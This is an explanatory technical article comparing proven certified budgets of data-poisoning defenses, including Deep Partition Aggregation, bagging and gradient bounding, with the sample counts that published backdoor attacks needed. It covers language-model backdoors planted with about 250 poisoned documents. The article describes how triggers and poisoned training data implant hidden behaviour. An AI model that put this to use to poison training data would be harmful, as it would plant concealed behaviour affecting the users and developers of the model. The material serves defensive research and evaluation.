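# Certified poisoning budgets compared with the budgets of working backdoor attacks

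## What do a certified budget and an attack budget each measure?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, through the data it learns from. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, called the training set. An attacker who can insert or alter some of those examples, which are then called poisoned samples, can influence what the model does later without touching the model itself. Attackers have this opportunity because developers gather training data in bulk from places they do not control. Language models learn largely from the public web, which adversaries can easily manipulate, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

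Some poisoning makes a model worse overall, while a backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only on triggered inputs, which contain a trigger chosen by the attacker. The trigger might be a small black square in the middle of a photograph or a particular phrase at the end of a prompt. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so a standard evaluation, which contains no triggers, can easily miss the backdoor.

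The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, planted backdoors in classifiers for a low-resolution version of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. To measure the ASR, they pasted the trigger, a black square, onto all 50,000 validation images and counted how many the model put into the attacker's category. In one experiment by Souly and colleagues, the ASR is the share of triggered prompts after which a language model switches from English to German. The attack budget is the number of poisoned samples the attacker used, or their share of the training set.

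Most defenses against poisoning are supported by experiments showing that they weaken known attacks. Stronger attacks adapted to the defense often break it later, and *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) presents certified defenses as a way to end this cycle. A certificate is a proof that one prediction stays the same under every change to the training set within a stated budget, including changes that no attacker has thought of yet. The certified budget is the largest number of changes that the proof covers for that prediction. Because this budget varies between test inputs, researchers summarize a test set with a certified accuracy curve, which plots, for each budget, the share of inputs that are both classified correctly and certified. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the budget at which certified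 accuracy is 50% as its single summary figure. Its best figure against general poisoning is 9 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories.

Older work sometimes uses "certified" for a different kind of guarantee, about average accuracy on test data drawn from the same distribution as the clean training data. Levine and Feizi distinguish the two because average accuracy doesn't determine the result for any particular input.

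### One threshold, bounded from two sides

A certified budget and an attack budget both carry information about a third number, which in most cases nobody knows. Fix a training procedure, a clean training set and an input *x*. Let *m*(*x*) be the smallest number of changes to the training set after which the procedure yields a model with a different prediction on *x*. If a certificate covers *r* changes, then no set of *r* or fewer changes alters the prediction, so *m*(*x*) is larger than *r*. If an attacker alters the prediction with *b* changes, then *m*(*x*) is at most *b*. Together:

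*r* < *m*(*x*) ≤ *b*

As a hypothetical example, suppose the true threshold for a photograph is 40 changes. A certificate for 9 changes and a report of an attack that succeeded with 250 would then both be correct. Together they show only that the threshold lies between 9 and 250, and a better proof or attack would narrow that range. The two results would contradict each other only if the attack succeeded within the certified budget, against the same training procedure and with changes of the kind the certificate covers.

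The definition requires a fixed training procedure, including its random choices. Training normally starts from random parameters and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can disagree about a borderline input. Levine and Feizi remove this randomness by sorting the samples before training and setting the random seed. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) also assumes fixed initial parameters and data order, and states that its guarantees apply only to that one seed.

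The threshold is also specific to each input. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of handwritten digits. A "1" is usually easy to recognize after little training, whereas a "6", an "8" or a "9" looks more like other digits, so there is no reason to expect all of them to withstand the same amount of poison.

Any set of changes that flips a prediction gives an upper bound on the smallest number needed. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip a given prediction of a simple linear text classifier. Trying every subset would take too much computation, so they estimated the effect of removing each text and collected the most influential ones until their estimated combined effect was enough to flip the prediction. In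 one case, the classifier wrongly marked a favorable film review as negative, but would have marked it positive if one superficially similar negative review had been removed from the training set. The threshold in that case is exactly one, because the prediction stays the same if nothing is removed.

Such cases are rare. On film reviews, with word counts as input, the basic search returned sets of 247 texts on average, and a refined search returned sets of 151 (the averages cover only those test reviews for which a search found a set). The classifier was the same both times. The better search lowered the upper bound, and the true minimum may be well below 151. Both searches also rely on an approximation, so a set gives a valid upper bound only if retraining confirms that the prediction flips. For tweets represented by a neural language model, the refined search proposed a set for 90% of test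 cases, but the prediction flipped after retraining in only 68%.

An unsuccessful search gives no bound. For a set of graded essays, the same method found a removal set for roughly one test case in ten. The other predictions may be robust, or the method may have been too weak to find the sets that would flip them. Any attack's failure at a given budget is likewise only weak evidence of robustness and never a certificate.

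For very small problems, it is possible to close the gap between the two bounds. Sosnin and colleagues write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem. Any valid solution is a working attack, any upper bound on the optimum is a certificate, and the two coincide once a solver reaches the optimum. They fix the number of changes and solve for the worst damage, rather than fixing the damage and solving for the number of changes. On a toy classification task with 100 training points and a linear model, the solver could prove within its one-hour limit that it had found the worst attack only when fewer than six labels were flipped. For six or more, it still produced a valid certificate, but a gap remained between that certificate and the best attack it had found. Since 100 points are already too many, exact thresholds for networks that learn from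 millions of images are unlikely soon, and the literature has to rely on the two bounds.

### Ensembles on one side, ordinary models on the other

The inequality above holds when *r* and *b* refer to the same training procedure. In most published work they refer to different procedures, and overlooking this is the easiest mistake to make when comparing them.

Certified budgets come mainly from models designed to be certified. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), the most popular way to get a provable guarantee is to train many models on different parts or random samples of the data and have them vote. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the defense of Levine and Feizi, splits the training set into disjoint partitions and trains one base model on each, so inserting or removing one sample can change only one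 vote. Jia and colleagues instead train each base model on a random subsample. Attack budgets come mostly from ordinary models without such protection. Souly and colleagues, for example, used 250 documents to plant backdoors in language models that were single networks, trained in the usual way on all the data.

An ensemble and a single network have different thresholds for the same input, even when they learn from the same training set. The certified budget of one and the attack budget of the other therefore don't bracket a single threshold, and the certified budget could even be larger. Levine and Feizi certify half the test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 insertions or deletions. An attack that fooled an undefended digit classifier with 100 poisoned images would not contradict that result. The same attack budget can also have different effects on the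 two kinds of model. With 32 poisoned images, Wang and Feizi's backdoor reached an ASR of 70% on a single network and 23% on a DPA ensemble of 16 base models.

Certificates for single models do exist, within narrow limits. The main example is *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a framework for bounding what poisoning can do to a model during training. One of its experiments covers a classifier of medical images during fine-tuning, a second round of training on new data, but that round trains only the network's last layer. The certified accuracy fell to the original model's level once the attacker could mislabel about 600 images in each batch of 6,000. That budget is a count per batch, so it must be converted before it can be compared with the 9 or the 500 above.

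### The units

Even certificates that look alike may need their budgets converted before they can be compared. DPA measures the attacker's changes by symmetric difference, the number of insertions plus removals needed to turn one training set into another. Altering a sample counts as two changes because the original is removed and the new version inserted. A label flip therefore also counts as two, unless the defense deals only with label flips, in which case each normally counts as one. For language models, the natural sample is a document, but training sets are measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

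| Quantity | Conversion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted or removed sample | 1 change in symmetric difference | A certified budget of 9 covers 9 insertions |
| One altered sample | 2 changes in symmetric difference | A certified budget of 9 covers 4 alterations |
| One flipped label | 2 changes in symmetric difference; 1 in a label-flip certificate | 9 changes cover 4 flips; a label-flip budget of 9 covers 9 |
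| One poisoned document | About 1,680 tokens on average in the experiments of Souly and colleagues | 250 documents hold 420,000 tokens |
| 420,000 poisoned tokens | A share that depends on the size of the training set | 0.0035% for a model with 600 million parameters, 0.00016% for one with 13 billion |
| 0.1% of the training set | A count that depends on the size of the training set | 50 images in CIFAR-10, 1,281 in ImageNet |

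Altering an existing image counts as two changes, so the CIFAR-10 budget of 9 allows nine insertions but only four alterations, with one change left for an insertion or removal. Nine insertions are 0.018% of the 50,000 images, and four alterations are 0.008%.

Jia and colleagues count each modified, deleted or inserted example as one change, so a budget of 100 covers 100 modified examples, whereas a DPA budget of 100 covers 50. Rose and Oprea count only replaced samples and exclude insertions and deletions from their threat model. They also set separate limits on how far the attacker may shift a sample's features, its label and the test input. A certificate against 100 slightly altered images is weaker than one against 100 arbitrary images, even though both budgets are 100.

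Upper bounds also depend on the kind of change. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, report that relabeling fewer than 2% of the training points was always enough to flip a prediction of the simple two-class models they studied. This is an upper bound on the threshold for relabeling, and the thresholds for removal or insertion may be quite different.

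A budget given as a percentage doesn't show how much data an attacker has to produce. Earlier work on poisoning the main training phase of language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, for example 0.1%. For the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model of Souly and colleagues, that share would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used. An attack budget in percent can be compared with a certified budget in samples only if the size of the training set is known.

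### One prediction or most triggered inputs

The threshold *m*(*x*) exactly fits an attacker who wants the model to get one chosen input wrong, such as a particular photograph, and does not care which wrong answer it gives. Sosnin and colleagues call an attack on selected inputs targeted, and Wang and colleagues call such an attack triggerless if it leaves those inputs unmodified. An attacker who wants one specific wrong answer may need more than *m*(*x*) changes, because the fewest changes that alter the prediction may not produce that answer.

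A backdoor attack is harder than changing a single prediction. It must produce the attacker's chosen behavior on most triggered inputs, including ones the attacker has never seen, while the model still works normally without the trigger. In Wang and Feizi's experiment, 128 poisoned images gave an ASR of 95% on the single network, so one poisoned training set caused more than 47,000 validation images to be misclassified when triggered. For each of those triggered images, 128 is an upper bound on the threshold. The bound is probably loose, because the same 128 images had to work for all of them, and a set made for one image might be much smaller. A certificate protects one prediction even against a poisoned set made specifically for it. Part of the gap between published certified budgets and published backdoor budgets therefore comes from the difference between the two tasks, and would remain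 even if every proof were as tight as possible.

Text generation also requires a definition of a changed prediction. A classifier returns one label from a fixed list, so its prediction changes only when the label does. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after the trigger and measured the rise in perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, so the budget they report depends on that cutoff. A certificate for the same behavior would need to define when the output counts as unchanged, which certificates for image classifiers did not have to do.

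## How does a defense compute a certified budget?

A defense usually computes a certified budget by limiting how much each training sample can influence the model, then calculating how many samples it would take to change the prediction. This calculation is needed because failed attacks, however many there are, can't prove that every attack within the budget would fail. DPA is the simplest such defense, and its calculation only requires counting votes.

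### Hashing, training and voting

Levine and Feizi build a DPA ensemble of *k* base models in four steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning a sample into a whole number, assigns each training sample to one of *k* partitions. For images, they add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder as the partition's number.
2. They train one base model on each partition.
3. For a test input, each base model votes for one class.
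4. The ensemble returns the class with the most votes. In a tie, it returns the class with the smallest index, meaning the one that comes first in a fixed list of classes.

The hash must depend only on the sample itself. If a defense instead put the first 1,000 images into one partition, the next 1,000 into another, and so on, an attacker could alter every partition by inserting a single image at the beginning, which would push every later image back one place. With a hash, the new image lands in one partition and all the other images stay where they were. The hash can be public. An attacker who knows it can choose the partition for each poisoned image, but the proof below covers the worst such choice.

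The fixed random seed matters too, because without it a partition that the attacker never touched could still produce a different vote. Levine and Feizi use the partition's number as the seed, which makes the base models' outputs slightly less alike while keeping them deterministic.

### The theorem, its proof and an example

Let *n*₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up (if several classes tie for second place, the one with the smallest index counts as the runner-up). Let *t* be 1 if the runner-up has a smaller index than the winner, and 0 otherwise. The certified budget, in insertions plus removals, is

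*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Inserting or removing one sample changes the contents of only one partition. The other base models train on the same data as before and cast the same votes, so *r* changes to the training set can alter at most *r* votes. Each altered vote reduces the winner's lead over a rival by at most two, when a base model switches from the winner to that rival. After *r* changes, the winner's lead over the runner-up is therefore at least *n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*r*. The formula limits *r* so that this bound is at least *t*, which keeps the winner at least level with the runner-up, and strictly ahead if the runner-up would win a tie. The same holds for every other class, because none of them started closer to winning.

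Suppose that in an ensemble of 50 base models, 36 classify a photograph as a cat, 10 as a dog and 4 as something else. If "cat" comes before "dog" in the list of classes, the budget is (36 − 10) / 2 = 13. If "dog" comes first, it is (36 − 10 − 1) / 2 = 12.5, rounded down to 12. The table shows the votes as an attacker changes cat votes to dog votes one at a time.

| Votes turned | Cat | Dog | Prediction if "cat" comes first | Prediction if "dog" comes first |
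|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 10 | Cat | Cat |
| 12 | 24 | 22 | Cat | Cat |
| 13 | 23 | 23 | Cat (wins the tie) | Dog (wins the tie) |
| 14 | 22 | 24 | Dog | Dog |

One poisoned sample beyond the budget is enough to change the prediction if every earlier one has turned a vote. The four votes for other classes don't affect the calculation, because turning one of them into a dog vote would reduce the cat's lead by only one, and an attacker does better by turning cat votes.

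If an attacker can change labels but not images, the same argument gives larger budgets. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case assigns images to partitions without using their labels, so a flipped label affects only one partition, whereas an altered image may move from one partition to another and affect both. Because the attacker cannot change the images, every base model can learn general visual features from all of them and use labels only from its own partition. This makes the base models more accurate, so their votes agree more often and the leads grow.

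### Why the budget stops at half the base models

The winning class can lead by at most *k* votes, when the vote is unanimous, so a DPA budget can't exceed *k*/2. For 50 base models the maximum is 25, or 24 if any class comes before the winner in the list. The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formula. To raise the maximum, a defender has to train more base models, each on a smaller part of the data.

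*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives the corresponding limit for ensembles whose base models share training data. No prediction is safe once the attacker controls enough samples to affect more than half of the base models. If each sample is used to train at most 10 of 1,000 base models, the attacker needs at least 51 samples. In an ordinary random ensemble, some samples appear by chance in many more training subsets than others, and an attacker can target those.

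Both limits assume that an attacker who changes a base model's training data in any way controls that model completely. Chen and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and Levine and Feizi's proof makes it by letting the attacker choose every affected vote. One strange photograph among 1,000 normal ones would rarely give an attacker that much control, and a later section looks at how pessimistic the assumption is. The proof needs the assumption because it uses no information about how the base models learn, which is also why it holds for any network and any deterministic training method.

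Under this assumption, a better proof can't improve much on the DPA formula. Chen and colleagues show that their own bound, which works in the same way, is the best possible given only the subsets and the base models' predictions. Larger budgets require either a different way of distributing the data or more information from each base model.

### Finite Aggregation: sharing samples between base models

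*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) changes how the training data is divided among the base models. It adds a second setting, *d*, the number of base models that use each sample. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, a hash first splits the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 into 50 × 32 = 1,600 partitions of about 31 images. A second hash then sends each partition to 32 of 1,600 base models, so that every base model receives 32 partitions, or about 1,000 images. Each base model has as much data as in a DPA ensemble of 50, and each sample still reaches one fiftieth of the base models.

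Finite Aggregation's gain over DPA comes from how the 32 base models that use one partition vote. Against DPA, an attacker who wants the answer "dog" can aim every poisoned sample at a base model that votes "cat", and each one reduces the lead by the full two votes. In Finite Aggregation, a poisoned sample reaches a fixed group of 32 base models, and often some of them don't vote "cat". Turning a cat voter reduces the lead by two, turning a voter for a third class reduces it by one, and a model that already votes "dog" can't reduce it further. For each partition, the defender adds up these reductions to find the most that poison there could reduce the lead. The defender then combines these totals, starting with the largest, and the certified budget is the largest number of partitions whose combined total can't overturn the lead.

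If the 1,600 base models vote in the same proportions as the 50 did, the cat gets 1,152 votes, the dog 320 and the other classes 128, so the lead is 832. If an attacker could find partitions with 32 cat voters each, each sample would remove 64 votes from the lead, and the budget would be 832 / 64 = 13, as before. But suppose the most damaging partitions reach only 28 cat voters, and the other four models already vote "dog". One sample then removes at most 56 votes from the lead, and the budget rises to 14.

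Gains of about that size are typical. In this configuration, Wang and colleagues found that 38% of the test images got a larger budget than DPA's flat deduction gives with the same base models. The average increase for those images was 1.2 changes. The new calculation never gives a lower budget than the flat deduction, but the defender has to train 32 times as many base models to use it.

### Run-Off Election: using the votes that DPA ignores

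A neural network computes a score, called a logit, for every class, so even a base model that votes for a third class ranks cat and dog relative to each other. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores to hold a vote in two rounds. In the first round, each base model votes for its highest-scoring class, and the two classes with the most votes advance. In the second, every base model votes for whichever of those two it scores higher.

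In the example, the four base models that voted for other classes now choose between "cat" and "dog". If all four rank "cat" higher, the second round ends 40 to 10, and overturning that result takes more than 15 changes. A plain vote of the same base models had a budget of 13.

The certificate has to cover more than the final count, because an attacker now has several ways to win:

- The attacker can turn enough cat votes into dog votes to reverse the second round.
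- Two other classes can overtake the cat in the first round, so that it never reaches the second.
- A third class, such as "deer", can push the dog out of the first round and then beat the cat in the second. For this, the attacker may even take votes away from the dog.

For each route, Rezaei and colleagues calculate a number of poisoned samples below which it can't succeed, and the smallest of these numbers sets the budget. The calculation is most complicated for the first-round elimination, because the attacker has to divide the changed votes between two rival classes. A vote that moves from the cat to one rival reduces the cat's lead over that rival by two and over the other by one. A short program checks all the ways of dividing the votes and finds the one that needs the fewest changes. With 36 votes for the cat, 10 for the dog and at most 4 for any other class, eliminating the cat in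 the first round takes at least 20 changes. The second round takes fewer, so it sets the budget, which is 15 as long as no third class would do better than the dog in a direct contest with the cat.

The extra votes can also help the runner-up. If all four undecided base models ranked "dog" higher, the second round would end 36 to 14 and the budget would fall to 11. In experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, the method was slightly less accurate than a plain vote when there was no poisoning, and it helped mainly against larger attacks. Its advantage over Finite Aggregation is shorter training, because it uses the base models that DPA has already trained. For one CIFAR-10 ensemble with *k* = 250, training took about 3 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation with *d* = 16. The two methods can also be combined.

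### Bagging: random subsamples and a confidence level

Jia and colleagues use bagging, an older ensemble method. Each base model learns from a small random subsample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so the same image can appear twice. For a given test input, a base model trained this way predicts each class with some probability. The ideal ensemble returns the class with the highest probability.

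The budget follows from the chance that a subsample contains poison. If the training set has *n* samples, the attacker has modified *r* of them and a subsample contains *s* draws, then the probability that it includes at least one modified sample is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)<sup>*s*</sup>

All other subsamples produce the same base models. In the worst case, the winner's probability falls by *q* and the runner-up's rises by *q*, so the prediction is safe if *q* is smaller than half the lead. DPA uses the same argument with votes instead of probabilities.

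Suppose that the cat has a probability of 72% and the dog 20%, as in the example above, and that each subsample contains 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Half the cat's lead is 26 percentage points. With 15 modified images, 25.9% of subsamples contain at least one of them, and with 16, 27.4% do. The certified budget is therefore 15, the largest number that keeps the share below 26%. The formulas of Jia and colleagues give a budget of 20 for an attacker who can only insert images. They give 36 for one who can only delete images, because a deletion never puts anything harmful into a subsample.

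Jia and colleagues prove that certifying a larger budget from these probabilities requires assumptions about how the base models learn. The assumption of complete control therefore applies here too.

In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities, because there are far too many possible subsamples to train a model on each. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 base models, count their votes and calculate a lower bound for the winner's probability and an upper bound for the runner-up's. If the runner-up's upper bound exceeds the winner's lower bound, the method gives no answer for that input. Using these bounds instead of the exact probabilities reduces the budget. If 720 of 1,000 base models vote "cat" and 200 vote "dog", the bounds at the paper's default settings are about 64% and 28%, and the budget in the example falls from 15 to 9.

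Those settings include a confidence level of 99.9%. Jia and colleagues divide the permitted error of 0.1% equally among the 10,000 test images, so if they repeated the entire procedure many times, at most one run in 1,000 should produce an incorrect budget for one or more images. The confidence level is not the percentage of attacks that fail or of certified predictions that are safe. The uncertainty comes only from the defender's random draw of subsamples, which may give a misleading estimate of the probabilities. If the estimates are right, the certificate holds against every attack within the budget. It applies to the ideal ensemble, though, and the 1,000 base models are only a sample of it.

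Wang and colleagues object that a service in use keeps receiving new inputs, so the total risk of error grows without limit. Dividing a permitted error chance of 0.1% among 10,000 images leaves one in ten million for each. After ten million inputs at that level, the guaranteed maximum chance of at least one error reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing. A defender could divide the permitted error more finely, but that would widen the bounds and shrink the budgets.

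DPA avoids this problem because its partitions are deterministic, and Levine and Feizi argue that it loses little as a result. In their example, 200 of 60,000 training labels are flipped, and each base model uses 50 labels. Random subsets expose 15.4% of the base models to a flipped label, while separate partitions expose at most 16.7%. The difference is small because 200 flips spread over 1,200 partitions seldom fall into the same one.

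Chen and colleagues remove the randomness from bagging. Their version, hash bagging, uses several hash functions that each divide the training set differently. A sample appears in at most one subset per hash function, and the defender can freely choose the number and size of the subsets.

Bagging is also one case of a wider technique called randomized smoothing, in which a defender averages predictions over many randomly altered copies of the data. The alteration may be a random subsample, as in bagging, or noise added to the images, the labels or the test input. Noise in the test input matters for backdoors because the attacker alters that input too. Until recently, each new combination of noise and attacker needed its own proof. Rose and Oprea replace these separate proofs with a general procedure. For each source of randomness, it bounds how far an attacker can shift the distribution of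 the randomized data. It then combines these bounds into one certificate. The bounds come from *f*-divergences, which measure the difference between two probability distributions.

### Certificates for a single model

All the defenses described so far need an ensemble. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single network trained in the normal way. Its framework, Abstract Gradient Training, produced the medical-image result in the previous section.

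Neural networks learn in steps. At each step, the training program uses a batch of samples to calculate a gradient, the direction in which each parameter should move to reduce the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. Abstract Gradient Training follows the same steps but also keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. The two limits are equal at the start. At each step, the program calculates the smallest and largest adjustments that any permitted poisoning of the current batch could cause, given that earlier poison may already have moved the parameters anywhere within their limits, and widens the limits accordingly. After the last step, the limits enclose every set of parameters that an attacker could have produced.

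To certify a prediction, the program calculates the range of scores that each class can receive from any parameters within the limits. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. The certificate follows the effect of each poisoned sample through the actual training steps, so it doesn't assume that one sample has full control over anything. If the attacker can insert arbitrary samples, however, the defender has to modify the training by capping the size of each sample's gradient, because otherwise one extreme sample could move the parameters by any amount.

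The method's weakness is that the limits grow too fast. The program computes each parameter's limits as if the attacker had poisoned the samples that do the most damage to that parameter. The worst samples for one parameter are rarely the worst for another, so no real attack could push all the parameters to their limits together. The excess carries over into the next step and grows. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often have to train with larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual, and their certificates are weaker for problems with many classes than for those with two.

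The medical-image experiment used a small network, with two convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in an image) and a final layer of 100 units. The network only had to distinguish normal from abnormal scans of the retina. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it without the rarest disease in the collection, then fine-tuned it with images of that disease added. They assumed that an attacker could have tampered only with the new images, which made up 3,000 of the 6,000 in each batch. The limit of about 600 wrong labels per batch is therefore 20% of the new images.

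A certificate that allows 600 wrong labels per batch also covers any 600 wrong labels in the whole training set, because no batch can contain more wrong labels than the set does. It covers a larger total if the wrong labels are spread so that no batch has more than 600, but only a defender who knows how they are spread can rely on that.

The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026 avoids the excess in these limits, but works only for toy problems. The approximate method needs much less computation and typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. On MNIST, Sosnin, Müller and their colleagues compared the approximate method with the label-flip variant of DPA and found no setting in which their method gave stronger certificates. However, DPA needed 3,000 base models, and therefore 3,000 times the storage.

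## How many poisoned samples have been certified, and at what cost in accuracy?

For image classifiers, published certified budgets range from a few changes to several thousand, depending on the task and on what the attacker can change. The figure quoted for a defense is usually one point on its certified accuracy curve, and two defenses can rank differently at other points.

### How to read a certified accuracy curve

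At a budget of zero, the curve's height is the clean accuracy, the share of test images that the ensemble classifies correctly without poisoning. The curve cannot rise as the budget grows, because a certificate for ten changes also covers nine. A DPA curve is at zero for every budget above *k*/2, the most that *k* base models can certify.

The table gives points from two DPA curves for CIFAR-10, which Wang and colleagues measured as a baseline for Finite Aggregation. The zeros follow from the ceiling of 25.

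| Budget (insertions plus removals) | Certified accuracy, 50 base models | Certified accuracy, 250 base models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10 | 46.4% | 44.3% |
| 20 | 19.4% | 34.0% |
| 30 | 0% | 25.8% |
| 40 | 0% | 19.0% |
| 50 | 0% | 13.6% |

In Levine and Feizi's results, an ensemble of 50 base models is 14 points more accurate than one of 250 when no training images are changed. The two are almost level at ten changes, and at 20 the larger ensemble certifies nearly twice as many images. The median certified budget, where certified accuracy falls to 50%, is 9 for the smaller ensemble and 5 for the larger. Comparing only the medians therefore favors the smaller ensemble, although the larger is the better choice for a defender worried about 20 poisoned images.

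Misclassified images greatly lower this median because they count as having no budget. Among the images that each ensemble classifies correctly, the order is reversed. The median budget is then between 10 and 15 for the smaller ensemble and between 20 and 30 for the larger one.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains 39,209 training photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. With 50 base models, DPA's certified accuracy on GTSRB is 88.8% at zero changes to the training set, 64.1% at 15 and 14.3% at 24, where a prediction is certified only if the models' vote is unanimous or nearly so. Certified accuracy falls steeply around the median of 20 changes, so the median gives little idea of how much protection remains against a few more.

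A comparison can also mix points from different curves by accident. Wang and colleagues compare DPA with methods that train on random subsamples, such as the bagging of Jia and colleagues. They report that DPA certifies more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against 10 changes and about 34% against 20, while the random methods certify less than 40% and less than 25%. The 46% comes from DPA's ensemble of 50 and the 34% from its ensemble of 250. DPA still leads with the ensemble of 250 alone, which certifies 44% and 34%, but only against an attacker who inserts images. If the attacker alters existing images instead, 10 alterations require a budget of 20 for DPA but only 10 for bagging. DPA then certifies 34% and bagging something below 40%, so either could be higher.

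### Why more base models can lower the median

The next table shows Levine and Feizi's results for DPA. The last column is *k*/2.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images per base model | Accuracy of one base model | Clean accuracy of the ensemble | Median certified budget | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.85% | 448 | 600 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.36% | 509 | 1,500 |
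| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.16% | 9 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.65% | 5 | 125 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.52% | none | 500 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.20% | 20 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.90% | 4 | 50 |

Apart from rounding and ties, a DPA budget is half the winner's lead in votes, which equals the ceiling multiplied by the lead as a share of all votes. Adding partitions raises the ceiling proportionally, but it also leaves each base model with fewer images, which makes the model less accurate and shrinks that share. The median budget rises only if the higher ceiling outweighs the smaller share.

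On MNIST, going from 1,200 to 3,000 partitions multiplies the ceiling by 2.5, but the median lead falls from about 75% of the votes to 34%, so the median budget rises by only 14%. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 partitions multiplies the ceiling by five, but the median lead falls from 36% to 4% and the median budget drops. With 1,000 partitions on CIFAR-10, there is no median budget because the ensemble misclassifies more than half of the test images before any attack. On GTSRB, doubling the number of partitions cuts the median lead from 80% to 8%.

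Voting preserves accuracy better than it preserves certified budgets. In the largest MNIST ensemble, a single base model is wrong about half the time, yet the ensemble is right 93% of the time because the wrong votes are spread over the nine other digits. These errors still make the right digit's winning margin much smaller, which lowers the certified budget.

The table also shows why budgets for MNIST are about fifty times those for CIFAR-10, although the two training sets are similar in size. A base model trained on 50 images classifies 77% of MNIST digits correctly but only 23% of CIFAR-10 photographs, so a defender can split the MNIST data into many more pieces. As shares of the training set, the best median budgets are 0.85% for MNIST, 0.05% for GTSRB and 0.018% for CIFAR-10. GTSRB ranks above CIFAR-10 even though it has more classes and fewer images. Levine and Feizi point out that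 a GTSRB class has fewer than 1,000 training images on average, so a budget of 20 is about 2% of a class, whereas a budget of 9 is less than 0.2% of a CIFAR-10 class.

### Gains from better aggregation

Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election certify larger budgets from the same data by counting votes more carefully. The table compares plain DPA, Finite Aggregation, and Finite Aggregation combined with Run-Off Election, using results from Wang and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues. *d* is the number of base models that share each sample under Finite Aggregation.

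| Dataset and setting | Budget | DPA | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with Run-Off Election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, *k* = 1,200, *d* = 16 | 400 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10, *k* = 50, *d* = 32 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10, *k* = 50, *d* = 32 | 20 | 19.4% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
| CIFAR-10, *k* = 250, *d* = 16 | 20 | 34.0% | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, *k* = 250, *d* = 16 | 50 | 13.6% | 15.8% | 20.5% |
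| GTSRB, *k* = 50, *d* = 32 | 15 | 64.1% | 66.3% | 67.8% |
| GTSRB, *k* = 100, *d* = 32 | 15 | 30.2% | 35.0% | 36.8% |

Together the two methods add between 3 and 7 percentage points in these cases. The improvement is small when measured in poisoned images. Finite Aggregation raises the median CIFAR-10 budget for *k* = 50 from 9 to at least 10, and the ceiling stays at 25 regardless of the vote-counting method. The gain is larger where budgets are larger. On MNIST with *d* = 32, 58% of test images get a bigger budget than DPA's formula would give for the same base models, by an average of 18 changes.

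Finite Aggregation has almost no effect on clean accuracy, which was 70.2% for DPA and 70.4% with *d* = 32 on CIFAR-10. It requires extra training, however, and a small *d* may not improve certified accuracy. On GTSRB with *k* = 50 and *d* = 8, certified accuracy at 15 changes was 0.8 points lower than for DPA. The proof that the new calculation is never worse still holds, because it compares two calculations for the same set of base models, while the GTSRB results came from two different sets.

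For CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, Rezaei and colleagues found that adding Run-Off Election to a plain DPA ensemble certified more images against larger attacks (all budgets from 15 upward) than Finite Aggregation with *d* = 32. The Run-Off Election ensemble needed one thirty-second as much training.

Rezaei and colleagues also report a much larger gain from training *d* networks on each partition with different random seeds and averaging their scores before the run-off. For CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, this certified 47.6% of test images against 20 changes, almost 28 percentage points more than Finite Aggregation. If that result is right, the median for 50 partitions is at least 18, twice DPA's.

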